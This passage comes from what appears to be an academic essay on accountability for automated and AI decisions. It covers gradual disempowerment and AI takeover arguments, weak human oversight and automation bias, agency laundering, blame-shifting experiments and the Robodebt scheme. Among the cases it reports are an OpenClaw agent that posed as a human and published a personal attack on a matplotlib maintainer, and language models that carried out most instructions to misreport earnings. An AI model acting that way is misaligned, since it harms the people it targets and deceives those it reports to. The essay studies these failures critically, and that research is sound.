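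Neither study provides much evidence about the dispatchers, because the doctors kept examining patients themselves throughout, while the dispatchers stopped doing their job altogether. A utility also loses the skill once all its dispatchers have retired, even if none of them forgot anything.

### "We could not stop it"

When a system in its tenth year of running the grid cuts power to a hospital, the managers may say that they could not have stopped it. This may be literally true if nobody is left who can run the grid by hand. More often, they mean that stopping the system would have done more harm than leaving it on. That is a justification in Gardner's sense, not a claim that they were unable to act, and they still have to show how they compared the harms.

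Keeping the system may well do less harm than returning to manual control. Suppose the system wrongly disconnects a hospital once every two years, and dispatchers would make five such mistakes during the eighteen months they need to relearn manual control. Even if they never made another, it would take ten years from the start of the switch for the system to have made as many. A conscientious manager might reasonably keep the system, even though anyone could have switched it off in an evening during its first year. By the time the next manager takes over, switching will do even more harm, so the reason to keep the system will be stronger.

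Stopping the system is rarely the only option. Without any dispatchers, the utility could still freeze the system's learning or forbid it to disconnect hospitals. So even when a manager truthfully says "we could not stop it", the more relevant question may be whether the utility could have changed it. The excuse is stronger if only the developer can change the system and the developer has gone out of business, but then someone should ask why the utility signed a contract that allowed this.

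Dependence on a system also differs from loss of control. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), handing authority to AI does not permanently disempower people if they keep effective rights to decide, have something to replace the system with, and have institutions that can revise the arrangement. The paper is about much larger catastrophes, but the distinction applies here. In the tenth year, the utility's board can still vote to drop the system, and the regulator can still order it to. But they have no replacement ready, so the vote would achieve nothing for a year and a half. Whether the managers can use helplessness as an excuse when their own organisation created it depends on how far responsibility extends back to earlier choices.

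### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues extend this worry from single organisations to entire societies, under the name *gradual disempowerment*. They argue that governments and economies serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because governments and firms need people to do the work. They think the importance of this need for workers is easy to underestimate because no one has ever seen a society without it.

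A state needs taxpayers, so it has a reason to keep them productive and educated. It needs police and soldiers, who come from the population and may refuse to fire on it. It needs officials and judges, who apply the law with some discretion. If AI takes over most of this work, the state can fund itself by taxing AI companies, enforce its orders with machines, and govern through laws so complicated that citizens need an AI to understand them. Elections may continue, but the government loses less by ignoring the voters, and this can happen without anyone planning it or any machine seizing power.

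Kulveit and colleagues argue that when one part of society tries to correct a problem in another, it can shift the problem elsewhere. If the state supports people who lose their jobs, for example, those people come to depend more on the state while the state comes to depend less on them. Companies that profit from replacing workers can also spend some of the profit on lobbying against restrictions.

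On Bovens's account of accountability, a forum must be able to impose consequences on those who answer to it, and it can do so largely because they need it. A minister who depends on taxpayers for a budget and on civil servants to carry out orders has practical reasons to turn up and explain. If the argument is right, those reasons weaken, even when everyone can see who is to blame.

Kulveit and colleagues' main evidence about states is an analogy with "rentier states", which rely largely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Norway is an obvious challenge to the analogy because it has a great deal of oil and remains thoroughly democratic. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that good institutions can outlast some of the pressures that helped create them. But Norway still taxes its citizens heavily and needs them to work,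 so it is a weak test of what happens when a state needs hardly anyone.

### Who would lose power?

In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes, Tom Davidson asks who would be disempowered. He argues that human labour may become worthless, but people will still own companies and land and receive the income from them. Presidents and heads of AI companies will still hold their offices. They are few enough to coordinate, and if their AI systems are truthful, they will hear about a coming disaster in good time. Davidson therefore expects gradual disempowerment to concentrate power in a small group rather than take it from everyone, unless the AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims nobody wanted them to have. He guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power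 or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

If a few people end up with the power, there is no responsibility gap, because they have both control and knowledge, even though nobody can hold them accountable any longer. A gap would open only if they too had lost control of the system.

Leaders could lose control while keeping their titles. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has no say in how much it collects or where the money goes. English kings did not lose their powers without noticing, though. Charles I fought a civil war over his and was beheaded. People who hold power generally notice when they are losing it, and a president would probably notice at least as much as a king did.

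Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a related objection from sociology. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, feedback always makes matters worse, and there is little room for strikes, protest movements or political conflict. Jedlička argues that people will react to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it does, so the path may branch or reverse. This seems a fair criticism of any smooth forecast, but it does not show that people will react early enough or target the right problem.

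Davidson also thinks a gradual problem is easier to deal with because people can respond as it appears. For critical social functions, this is his weakest objection. People have more time to notice a slow process, but if stopping it gets harder every year, those who wait until the problem is obvious will have fewer ways to respond. The utility understood its situation far better in the tenth year than in the first, but could do much less about it.

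His remaining objection is that handing decisions to AI may be a good thing. People are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned system might run a benefits office more fairly than they do. If so, keeping people in charge for its own sake would also harm people. But someone must still be able to check whether the system is fairer, and to change it if it is not.

### Power gained and power lost

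Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, shows that AI gaining power does not necessarily mean humans lose it, though many versions of the worry quickly infer one from the other. He distinguishes *power-over*, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not, from *power-to*, the ability to do a broad range of things. If someone has illegitimate power over another person, that person is disempowered by definition. But one person can gain power-to without others losing it. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do much more than before, while the patients, now healthy, can do more as well.

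The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is that money and technology are useful for almost any goal. This argument concerns power-to, the ability to achieve one's goals. Concluding that humans will lose power requires further claims, such as that the systems will take resources people need or find force more effective than trade. Bales considers several such claims and finds the case for the most radical kinds of disempowerment speculative.

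He writes about AI that actively seizes power, and he sets aside the possibility that widespread AI use makes the world too complex for people to shape. Still, the distinction is useful for slower cases. The utility lost control because it let its dispatchers go, not because the system was good at balancing the grid. It could have used the same system and kept them. An investigator who wants to know how much control remains should therefore look at what the people in charge can still do without the system, not only at what the system can do.

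### Putting a person in the loop

Governments often respond to such worries by requiring a person to stay "in the loop" for each decision. Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some stress officials' discretion to overrule it, and others require "meaningful" human input. The first kind looks the easiest to satisfy, because an agency can comply by paying someone to click "approve".

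Green objects mainly that people cannot do what these policies ask of them. He also argues that the policies make matters worse by creating a false sense of security. An agency that would never let a doubtful algorithm decide alone may feel comfortable using it once a person has to sign off on the result, and that person may then take the blame for the algorithm's errors.

To restore control, a reviewer needs information that would reveal a bad decision, time to consider it, the skill to reach an independent judgement, and a usable way to change the outcome. If any one of these is missing, the reviewer cannot restore control. The operator in the power case had a working button but too little time, because it had to be pressed within eight seconds.

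Whether reviewers have enough time is the easiest thing to check, because it takes only arithmetic. A hypothetical benefits agency uses an AI system to make 10,000 decisions a day and employs ten reviewers, who each work eight hours. If they never take a break, they have about 29 seconds per decision. That may be enough to confirm that a form has a signature, but it is not enough to read a medical history and decide whether the claimant can work.

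If a proper review takes ten minutes, the ten reviewers can complete 480 a day, or just under 5% of the total. The agency would need about 209 reviewers to cover everything, and would then gain little from having replaced its caseworkers. Green's remark, reported by Hindi (2025) in *Green*, that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review suggests that this problem is common.

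The agency would gain some control over the system if its reviewers examined 480 randomly chosen cases a day properly, instead of glancing at every file and signing it. If 2% of the system's decisions are wrong, it makes 200 errors a day, and perfect reviewers would find about ten of them. The other 190 claimants would still have wrong decisions. But the reviewers would find around fifty errors a week, enough to show that the system keeps rejecting, say, people with two part-time jobs, and the agency could then correct the rule for everyone.

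### Why reviewers agree with the machine

More time would not solve everything, because people tend to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Psychologists call this *automation bias*. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

Sánchez describes an experiment in which radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These figures do not show how accurate the radiologists would have been without suggestions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice left them less accurate than they were with no advice.

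The size of the effect varies widely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, and neither group followed wrong AI advice in more than 9% of cases. The experiment could not measure failures to act when the AI gives no warning. Those failures may matter more in a benefits office, where no one appeals on behalf of a claimant the system never flagged. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), studies disagree on whether time pressure makes the bias worse, and the effect may depend on the task. But 29 seconds is too short either way, since nobody can weigh evidence they have had no time to read.

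Training and explanations, the obvious remedies for overreliance on AI, have had mixed results. Sánchez reports that wrong advice misled even doctors trained to use AI, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that showing people the reasons for the machine's advice does not reliably help and sometimes makes them trust bad advice more. In an experiment with 2,784 people that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes, participants also corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. An agency that lets reviewers approve a decision with one click but makes them write a page to reject it is strongly steering them toward approval.

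In a trial that Sánchez reviews, however, doctors with access to GPT-4, an early language model, scored 76% on difficult diagnostic cases, against 74% for doctors without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The trial used written cases, not real patients, but results like this give managers a defensible reason to remove the human check. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts that institutions will treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and eliminate it. They will sometimes be right that it is a bottleneck, at least in the average case. But reviewers are there to catch the cases where the machine is badly wrong, and an average score is weak evidence of how often they would do so.

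Some ways of having doctors review a system's advice probably work better than others. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) recommends showing the system's confidence level and requiring doctors to explicitly confirm the advice before it enters a patient's record. Sánchez favours having doctors form their own view before they see the machine's, which at least gives them something to compare it with.

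Green would require an agency to show evidence that its human oversight works before relying on it. One way to get this evidence is to add decisions known to be wrong to the reviewers' queue and count how many they catch. Airports do something similar by adding images of fake weapons to luggage scans. If the reviewers catch thirty out of a hundred, the agency knows that they miss roughly 70% of such errors, and it can no longer claim to have believed that somebody was in control.

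## How people in charge use an AI system to avoid answering for its results

Suppose the benefits agency runs that test, learns that its reviewers miss most of the planted errors, and keeps assuring claimants that a trained caseworker checks every decision. A claimant who complains is told that the system recommended the rejection and a caseworker confirmed it. The managers have as much control as before, but they have made it harder for anyone to question how they use it.

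Rubel and colleagues call it agency laundering when a manager passes a decision through a committee or a computer so that it looks like a finding. The name comes from money laundering, in which a criminal might mix illicit cash with a restaurant's takings to make it look like ordinary income.

### The department chair and the school district

In their main example, which is deliberately petty, the chair of a university department wants to get rid of phlogiston studies, named after the substance that early chemists thought burning released. She could abolish the subject herself, but its scholars would be furious. So she appoints a committee of people she knows want it gone, and when people complain, she says the committee decided.

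In 2012, the school district in Houston, Texas, set out to fire its least effective teachers. It identified them with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS that uses test results to estimate how much each teacher contributed to pupils' progress. In the first three years, the district removed between 20% and 25% of the teachers it had rated ineffective. Teachers could not check their scores because the program was proprietary. The district told them it would not correct an individual score, because it would have to pay to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change every other teacher's score. The teachers sued, and according to Rubel and colleagues, the court agreed that the district had violated their right to due process.

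EVAAS is a statistical program, which is very different from a self-driving car, but laundering doesn't depend on the type of technology. Rubel and colleagues set five conditions for laundering, and we can check both cases against each one.

| Condition | The chair | The school district |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is morally responsible for an area of decisions | She controls the curriculum | It hires, promotes and fires teachers |
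| They give another person or process a causal part in those decisions | She appoints the committee | It brings in the EVAAS scores |
| They credit that person or process, openly or by implication, with qualities such as neutrality or reliability | She lets colleagues assume that the committee will weigh the evidence | It defends the scores as a reliable measure of student progress |
| This obscures how far their own actions explain the result | Colleagues see a committee's verdict and do not see that she picked it in advance | People discuss what the scores measure well and overlook the district's choice to fire teachers over results they only partly control |
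| They therefore fail to account properly for what happened | She explains why she formed a committee, but not why she wanted the subject gone | It tells teachers that they are ineffective, which the scores cannot establish |

The invented chair fits perfectly. Houston fits less well because of the fourth row. The American Statistical Association had warned in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on such test scores, so the district's reason for firing people was poor. But the district gave that reason openly, so the teachers could challenge it. They all knew the district had fired them, and they sued it.

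The district's refusal to correct scores is a clearer case of using the system to avoid responsibility. When a teacher said their score was wrong, the district cited the cost of computing. It had chosen a system in which every score depends on every other, and then used that feature as its excuse for not investigating complaints.

Delegating a decision is not always laundering. Rubel and colleagues describe a second chair who also wants to abolish phlogiston studies and knows that any full committee will vote to do so because the subject has few supporters. She leaves the decision to a committee anyway because she believes that departments should govern themselves. She owes her colleagues an explanation for forming the committee and can give an honest one. An observer could tell the two chairs apart only by knowing how each picked her committee and what she wrote to its members beforehand.

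The same contrast appears in how Uber, the ride-hailing company, keeps its drivers working. Uber's app shows drivers when they are close to their earnings goal for the day. This may be manipulative, but Uber admits the purpose is to keep them on the road. The app also shows where Uber expects fares to surge. If enough drivers respond, the surge disappears and they drive for ordinary fares. Travis Kalanick, then the company's chief executive, said that the market set the price. Rubel and colleagues count only the surge forecasts as laundering, because with these Uber presents the result of its own scheme as a fact about the world. A public body can do the same when it calls a score a "prediction" and then helps bring about the predicted outcome.

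Their example of a public body that avoided laundering is a court. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to crimes connected with a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. The judge gave him a sentence in the maximum range, mentioning a high-risk rating from COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, but also giving his own reasons. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence but prohibited judges from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to have independent reasons.

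Rubel and colleagues recognize that the score may have persuaded the judge and that he found his reasons afterwards. He would then be hiding the machine's influence, whereas laundering usually means hiding behind a machine. The experiments with radiologists make this a serious possibility. Requiring judges to give reasons cannot rule it out, because they can nearly always supply some, but it does ensure that the reasons are the judge's own and that a higher court can test them.

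### Why laundering is not a gap

To launder a decision is to use an AI system to avoid answering for it. Only someone responsible for the area the decision falls in can do this. In a responsibility gap, nobody is responsible, so there is nothing to launder, though the two cases may look alike from outside.

People who believe in responsibility gaps can make it easier for those in charge to avoid answering for an AI system's results. Rubel and colleagues return to Matthias's robot dog, which ran into a child, and imagine that the manufacturer sold it without fully testing whether it might knock a toddler over. That would be careless, and if the manufacturer then announced that machine learning is opaque and that no one could have anticipated the injury, it would also be hiding its carelessness. A philosophical argument that nobody can answer for learning machines is very useful to a company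 in this position, and the more widely people accept it, the fewer will ask to see the test results.

The argument can be convenient and still be true. A manufacturer that had tested the toy for months in homes with toddlers could honestly say the same thing. One rough way to tell the two manufacturers apart is to check whether they will show their test records, since a careful manufacturer can use them in its defence. Lawyers and trade secrets can also keep an innocent company quiet, so silence is only weak evidence of guilt. But a company that claims a responsibility gap and refuses to show its tests is asking people to take the most important part of its claim on trust.

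Laundering can also occur alongside a culpability gap, because being responsible for an area of decisions is different from being to blame for a particular harm. Rubel and colleagues say that someone can launder while meeting every other duty; the chair, for example, may have been right about phlogiston. In the innocent version of the power case, everyone at the utility was careful, so nobody is to blame for the deaths. If a spokesman then tells the families that the algorithm made the decision and that there is nothing more to say, the utility is still laundering, because it owes them its reasons for making hospitals only one factor among many.

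Rubel and colleagues leave open whether a person can launder agency unintentionally. The question matters a good deal in large organisations, where officials who say "the system decided" often believe it.

### Bugs, scapegoats and crumple zones

Laundering is one of several ways to avoid answering for an AI system's results. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) starts from four barriers to accountability that Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, described in 1996. All four could arise together in the power case. The utility could say that dozens of people worked on the system and that none of them ranked this hospital, which is the problem of many hands. Its engineers could blame a bug and treat bugs as unavoidable. Its spokesman could make the computer a scapegoat. The developer could rely on a licence under which it owns the software but accepts no liability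 for what the software does.

All of these statements might be true, but they become evasions when the speaker stops there. Someone decided how much testing to do before the bug could reach a hospital, and someone signed the licence.

Blaming the computer does not always work. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl give an example in an early version of *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021). Lufthansa's ticket prices rose sharply after its rival Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, and the airline blamed its automated booking system. The excuse did little to calm the public, and the president of Germany's cartel office replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms".

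Evasion can also happen without anyone making excuses. In his 2024 book *The Unaccountability Machine*, Dan Davies writes about *accountability sinks*, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as systems whose structure absorbs blame until nobody can be identified as the one who should answer. A dense bureaucracy or an opaque algorithm can be one. For example, a claimant might phone a benefits office about a rejection and reach a clerk who cannot change it. The clerk's supervisor can change it only where policy allows, and the policy is to follow the algorithm's score. The people who wrote the policy have never heard of this claimant. The claimant cannot find anyone to answer for the rejection, even though nobody has lied.

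An organisation may come to like having an accountability sink, a structure that leaves people with nowhere to complain. In 2022, Vesa and Tienari gave the name *rationalized unaccountability* to the ideology that defends this arrangement, in which managers present AI as objective and free of human influence and so shield themselves from consequences. The concept also helps explain how officials can avoid accountability without intending to, since those who sincerely think the system is objective will feel no need to hide anything.

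In all these cases blame moves away from people, but it can also move onto the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish's term *moral crumple zone* (2019) refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. A human working beside an automated system can protect an organisation in the same way, by taking the blame for an accident over which they had little control, as the operator with eight seconds to save the hospital could.

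Experiments give this idea some support. The published version of *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) cites one in which people shifted blame onto an effectively powerless delegate, and another in which delegating had already ruled out a fair result. It also cites findings that point the other way, since people who monitor an AI system seem to attract less blame for wrongdoing than people who work without one. Perhaps blame depends on whom the organisation names. The organisation can use both methods at once, telling claimants that the system made the decision and telling a court that a caseworker signed it.

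### "Regardless of effort"

Nguyen and colleagues go further than any of these writers, arguing that some combinations of people, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort". They call this *constitutive unaccountability*. They compare being accountable to being a company director, a position that an institution has to confer and that expertise alone doesn't give anyone. Institutions can confer accountability, they say, only on someone who can explain their conduct, submit to judgement and face consequences. If an arrangement includes no such person, nobody in it can be held accountable.

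To find out what such arrangements look like, they analysed 15 papers and 27 interviews with engineers, lawyers and researchers who work on AI, which they had recorded for another project. They identified 20 conditions that undermine accountability and turned each into a question, such as whether a specific person answers for bad outcomes, or whether the person formally responsible has the authority to intervene. They then used the questions to assess OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out long tasks for its user with little supervision, and found 17 of the 20 conditions.

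Much of their evidence comes from one incident. An OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a popular software library. After a maintainer rejected the code, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent's blog and social media accounts made it look like a human programmer, and the person operating it stayed unidentified for more than a week. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side.

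The agent had an operator who, as Nguyen and colleagues themselves say, deployed it and could have prevented the attack. A responsible person therefore exists, even though no one can find them, so the case doesn't show that accountability was impossible. Requiring every agent to carry its operator's registration would do much to solve this problem.

The phrase "regardless of effort" also overstates the argument. Nguyen and colleagues explain that no effort can succeed while the configuration persists, but that leaves open whether effort could change the configuration. Later they rank their conditions by how open they are to reform. They say that new rules, different liability regimes or better incentives would change most of them, though the people who profit from the present arrangement will resist. The only condition they place beyond all reform is the inability of AI systems to experience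 punishment or remorse.

The machine's incapacity does not stop its operator from answering for the results. Three of the 20 questions ask whether the AI is a legal person, is a natural person, or can learn from consequences. A chainsaw would fail all three, yet courts have no special difficulty deciding who is responsible for harm done with one. Any AI system in use today therefore already shows three of the conditions, and OpenClaw, which Nguyen and colleagues call the most autonomous agent with public documentation, was likely to show many of the rest. They admit that their choice of case may have raised the count. They also have no comparison case, and a ministry with paper files might well show ten of the conditions.

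One of the 20 conditions is the spread of stories in which AI is too complex to govern, and a company lawyer could quote the phrase "regardless of effort" to support such a story.

The papers contained 27 passages about companies that talk as if AI were beyond human control, but the interviews contained only four. Another 20 interview passages concerned people who build or run AI systems without knowing that any standards apply to them, a problem that appeared in none of the papers. These counts don't measure how common either problem is, and engineers are unlikely to volunteer that their firm uses its product to avoid blame. Even so, the counts suggest that scholars may be seeing strategy where there is often ignorance. Such ignorance is another example of the active responsibility gap, and the remedy is training.

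### Does it work?

Economists can test whether people shed blame by passing a decision on. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, had students in Zurich play in groups of four for 20 points, each worth about $2.40. Player A could choose a fair split of five points each, or an unfair one that gave nine points to A, nine to player B and one to each of two receivers. In the main version, with 144 students, A could also hand the choice to B, who would gain just as much from the unfair split. One of the receivers could then give up a point to take up to seven from the other players.

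Receivers took an average of 4.27 points from an A who chose the unfair split personally. When A delegated and B chose the unfair split, they took 1.31 from A and 3.96 from B. The students seem to have expected this, since 17% of the As delegated when nobody could punish and 56% did when receivers could. Delegating also had the highest expected payoff, at 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair split personally.

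In the version most interesting for AI, A could delegate only to a computerised die, which had a 40% chance of producing the unfair split. When it did, receivers took 2.98 points from A, compared with 4.64 when A chose the unfair split directly. Delegating to the die thus reduced A's punishment by about a third, while delegating to a human reduced it by more than two thirds.

When A delegated to a human, the total points A and B lost rose only slightly, from 5.0 to 5.3, so B took on the punishment that A avoided. When A rolled a die instead, the total fell from 5.0 to 3.7. That drop may not be a responsibility gap, because rolling the die carries a 40% risk of treating people unfairly, which is less bad than making sure of it, and A may therefore deserve a lighter punishment. However, the receivers didn't punish A consistently for taking that risk. They took only 0.56 points from an A whose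 die came up fair, although that A had done exactly the same thing.

Receivers did not become stricter with experience either. When another 96 students played the main version ten times, receivers kept sparing the As who delegated, and the share of As who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

Feier and colleagues used an algorithm instead of a die, which has no skill and so is a poor stand-in for an AI system. In their 2019 experiment at a German university, 149 people solved ten visual puzzles, and each then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's bonus. The delegate was a person for some choosers and, for the others, an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. The participant receiving the bonus could raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to €4, and said in advance what they would do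 after a success and after a failure.

After failures, choosers who had relied on their own work received an average of €0.85, and those who had relied on the algorithm received €1.30. When the alternative was a human delegate, the averages were €0.73 and €0.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that people may escape punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person.

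This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The sums are rewards, so even choosers who failed did not lose money on average. The algorithm's effect was barely statistically significant, and no reported test compares the effect of a machine with that of a human delegate, which is the comparison that matters most. Choosers who relied on the algorithm also did better by 32 cents after successes, compared with 44 cents after failures. The 32-cent difference could be due to chance, but if it isn't, participants may have approved of using the algorithm, and the effect would have little to do with blame.

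The choosers did not exploit the effect, if there was one. Although 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a person, that difference is again within the range of chance. The people most likely to delegate were those who thought they had done badly at the puzzles, which is a good reason to let someone else's answers count.

If people blame the person behind a machine less, they might be blaming the machine instead. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) surveyed two groups of about 200 Americans about bail cases from real COMPAS records in Florida. One group judged human and AI advisers, and the other judged human and AI decision-makers. Respondents blamed the AI about as much as the human, but did not blame either very much. They wanted both to justify themselves, and felt more strongly about this than about blame or compensation. They held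 humans more responsible than AI for doing the job properly.

A program has no money to compensate anyone and, on the standard view, cannot deserve blame, so blaming it does no good. The surveys included no questions about the court that had put the AI in place, so they cannot show whether blaming a machine reduces the blame people give its owner or only adds to the total. Using a machine to avoid blame works only in the first case.

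The more recent *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* examined delegation to a language model. Players behaved about as generously when the other side had chosen to let the model decide as when the model had been assigned at random. They also generally considered it appropriate to delegate openly. So the players did not seem to resent delegation itself, but the study did not cover cases in which someone had been harmed and was looking for a person to blame.

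### Asking a machine to cheat

People can be more tempted to act wrongly when they expect to have an excuse afterwards. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments on this, most of them using a die-roll game. Participants see a die roll, report the number and earn one cent for each point they report, so they can cheat by reporting a higher number.

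In the first study, with 597 Americans, 95% of those who reported ten die rolls themselves were honest. Others had a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it. When participants had to write a rule for each number, such as "if the die shows a two, report a six", about 75% were honest. When they trained the machine by picking one of three sets of examples, about half were. When they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% were. A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same results.

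The dial somewhat exaggerates the drop, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so moving it a single notch counted as cheating. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers instead. They think people dislike seeing themselves as cheats and that a vague instruction lets them avoid this, since turning a dial towards profit doesn't require writing down a lie. A benefits agency that tells its system to "maximise recovered overpayments" is giving a similarly vague instruction, and its director may never have to say, or even think, that some of the money will come from people who owe nothing.

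Giving instructions in plain language had much less effect. When 390 people wrote instructions for the die game, they asked machines to cheat about as often as they asked humans. In a second game, where players reported earnings for a tax that went to the Red Cross, they asked machines to declare 83% of the income and humans 85%. Humans and machines differed more in how often they complied. Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing lost them money. The four language models that Köbis and colleagues tested carried out about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the die game.

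The most effective safeguard tested was a line at the end of the user's instructions explicitly forbidding the model to misreport. All four models tested, including GPT-4, have since been overtaken, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models. The underlying worry predates AI. An official who wants something improper done has always needed willing subordinates, and some of them refuse.

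Köbis and colleagues also let participants choose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier rolls. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and they were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human. With a few cents at stake, they did what the department chair did when she gave her committee no instructions because she already knew how its members would vote.

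Some experiments find that delegation makes people behave worse, but *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that it made them behave more prosocially. The paper also cites earlier work in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a person. How people behave seems to depend heavily on the game.

### From the laboratory to the office

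Unlike court files, these experiments can hold the harm fixed, change only who carried it out, and measure how the blame changes. Bartling and Fischbacher's result is strong evidence that delegators escape blame, at least when the delegate is human. The evidence is only suggestive when the delegate is a machine. Köbis and colleagues' finding about vague instructions is solid, but it concerns temptation, not blame.

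These percentages cannot be assumed to hold for officials and companies. Players in the die game could earn at most 60 cents, and a manager with a career at stake might be more careful or much less careful. Despite the small stakes, the game predicts behaviour such as fare-dodging, according to Köbis and colleagues. But player A holds no office, whereas a school district has a duty to judge its teachers fairly. People might forgive the district less than they forgive a student in Zurich who passes a choice to a neighbour.

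Victims outside the laboratory also have more ways to respond. A receiver in the Zurich experiment had one chance to deduct points from a stranger. The Houston teachers could turn to a union and a court, and the cartel office could reject Lufthansa's excuse. Unlike the players, an institution can also make a rule requiring whoever deploys a system to answer for it, whatever the public feels.

The games also give the victims more information than they would have in a real case. The receivers in Zurich knew the options and who had delegated, and in the die version they also knew the odds. They let A off lightly even with all these facts. Laundering depends on hiding such facts, so a real launderer has an advantage that A never had. A closer test would let A find out in advance what the machine was going to do, and would make the receivers pay points to learn whether A had known. None of these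 experiments did that. In a real agency, finding out is far harder than paying a point, and the person who holds the file is often the one it incriminates.

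## Who answered in actual cases: benefits, prosecutions, AI agents and war

Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients of owing it money. Getting the files required a royal commission, an inquiry with the power to compel evidence. The commission obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the overview of its findings. Few people harmed by an automated system get that much help. But once someone has gone through the papers, they can ask who had authority over the system, who could have foreseen the harm, what excuse they gave, whom an official body found responsible, and who paid or faced punishment.

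Robodebt and the British Post Office's Horizon system are older and simpler than modern AI, and both are extensively documented in public. Two cases from 2026, a break-in by an AI agent and a missile strike on a school, involve current AI, but far less public information about them is available.

### Robodebt and the averaged fortnight

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services compared the income recipients reported with what their employers told the tax office, and staff investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year. Robodebt, which the government adopted in 2015, was a plan to pursue 866,857 mismatches from three past years with as little staff time as possible. Recipients had to go online and explain the difference. If they did not reply, or simply confirmed their employer's figure,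 the system spread that figure evenly over the period and charged them for any fortnight in which the averaged income was too high for the benefit they had received.

Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing for the other half and received exactly the benefits the law entitled her to. Averaging spreads her A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$500 in each fortnight she was on benefits, which can be enough to produce a debt.

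This mistake was predictable from simple division. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had dealt with. Recipients could not work out how their debts arose because the notices did not explain the calculation. Officials also deliberately left the compliance section's telephone number off the letters so that people would use the website. The department made school arithmetic opaque by leaving information out of a letter, whereas philosophers usually discuss opacity as a feature of neural networks.

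Ministers and senior officials had the authority to prevent this and had warnings. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that averaging might not comply with it. In February 2015, officials told ministers in writing that the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, signed that document. Eleven days later, officials had a draft Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging and stated that no new law was necessary.

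Catherine Holmes, the royal commissioner, concluded that the scheme's unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty were apparent by the start of 2017. Newspapers were running many stories about false debts, and the national body for community services had written to the responsible minister explaining what was wrong with averaging. The government continued the scheme for almost three more years.

The scheme continued despite repeated doubts about its legality. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined it in 2017, Social Services sent him a new opinion from an in-house lawyer supporting averaging and at first held back the 2014 warning. He reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers then used his report against their critics. Members of an administrative tribunal threw out some debts because an average does not prove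 what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Human Services dealt with those debts but kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so few people knew about them. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted an opinion that averaging was not permissible, but officials neither had it finalised nor acted on it. When a recipient went to court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt to nil, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule.

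Australia therefore had several forums in Bovens's sense. But the ombudsman relied on what the departments told him, and the tribunal could correct only the debt it was reviewing.

Automation mattered mainly because of its scale, which also weakens the main excuse. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, told Social Services that averaging would be used only as a last resort, after staff had looked into a case. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* reports that he knew his department could investigate fewer than 30,000 cases a year by hand. At that rate, the planned cases would have taken nearly three decades, but the plan allowed three years.

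### "But I wasn't told"

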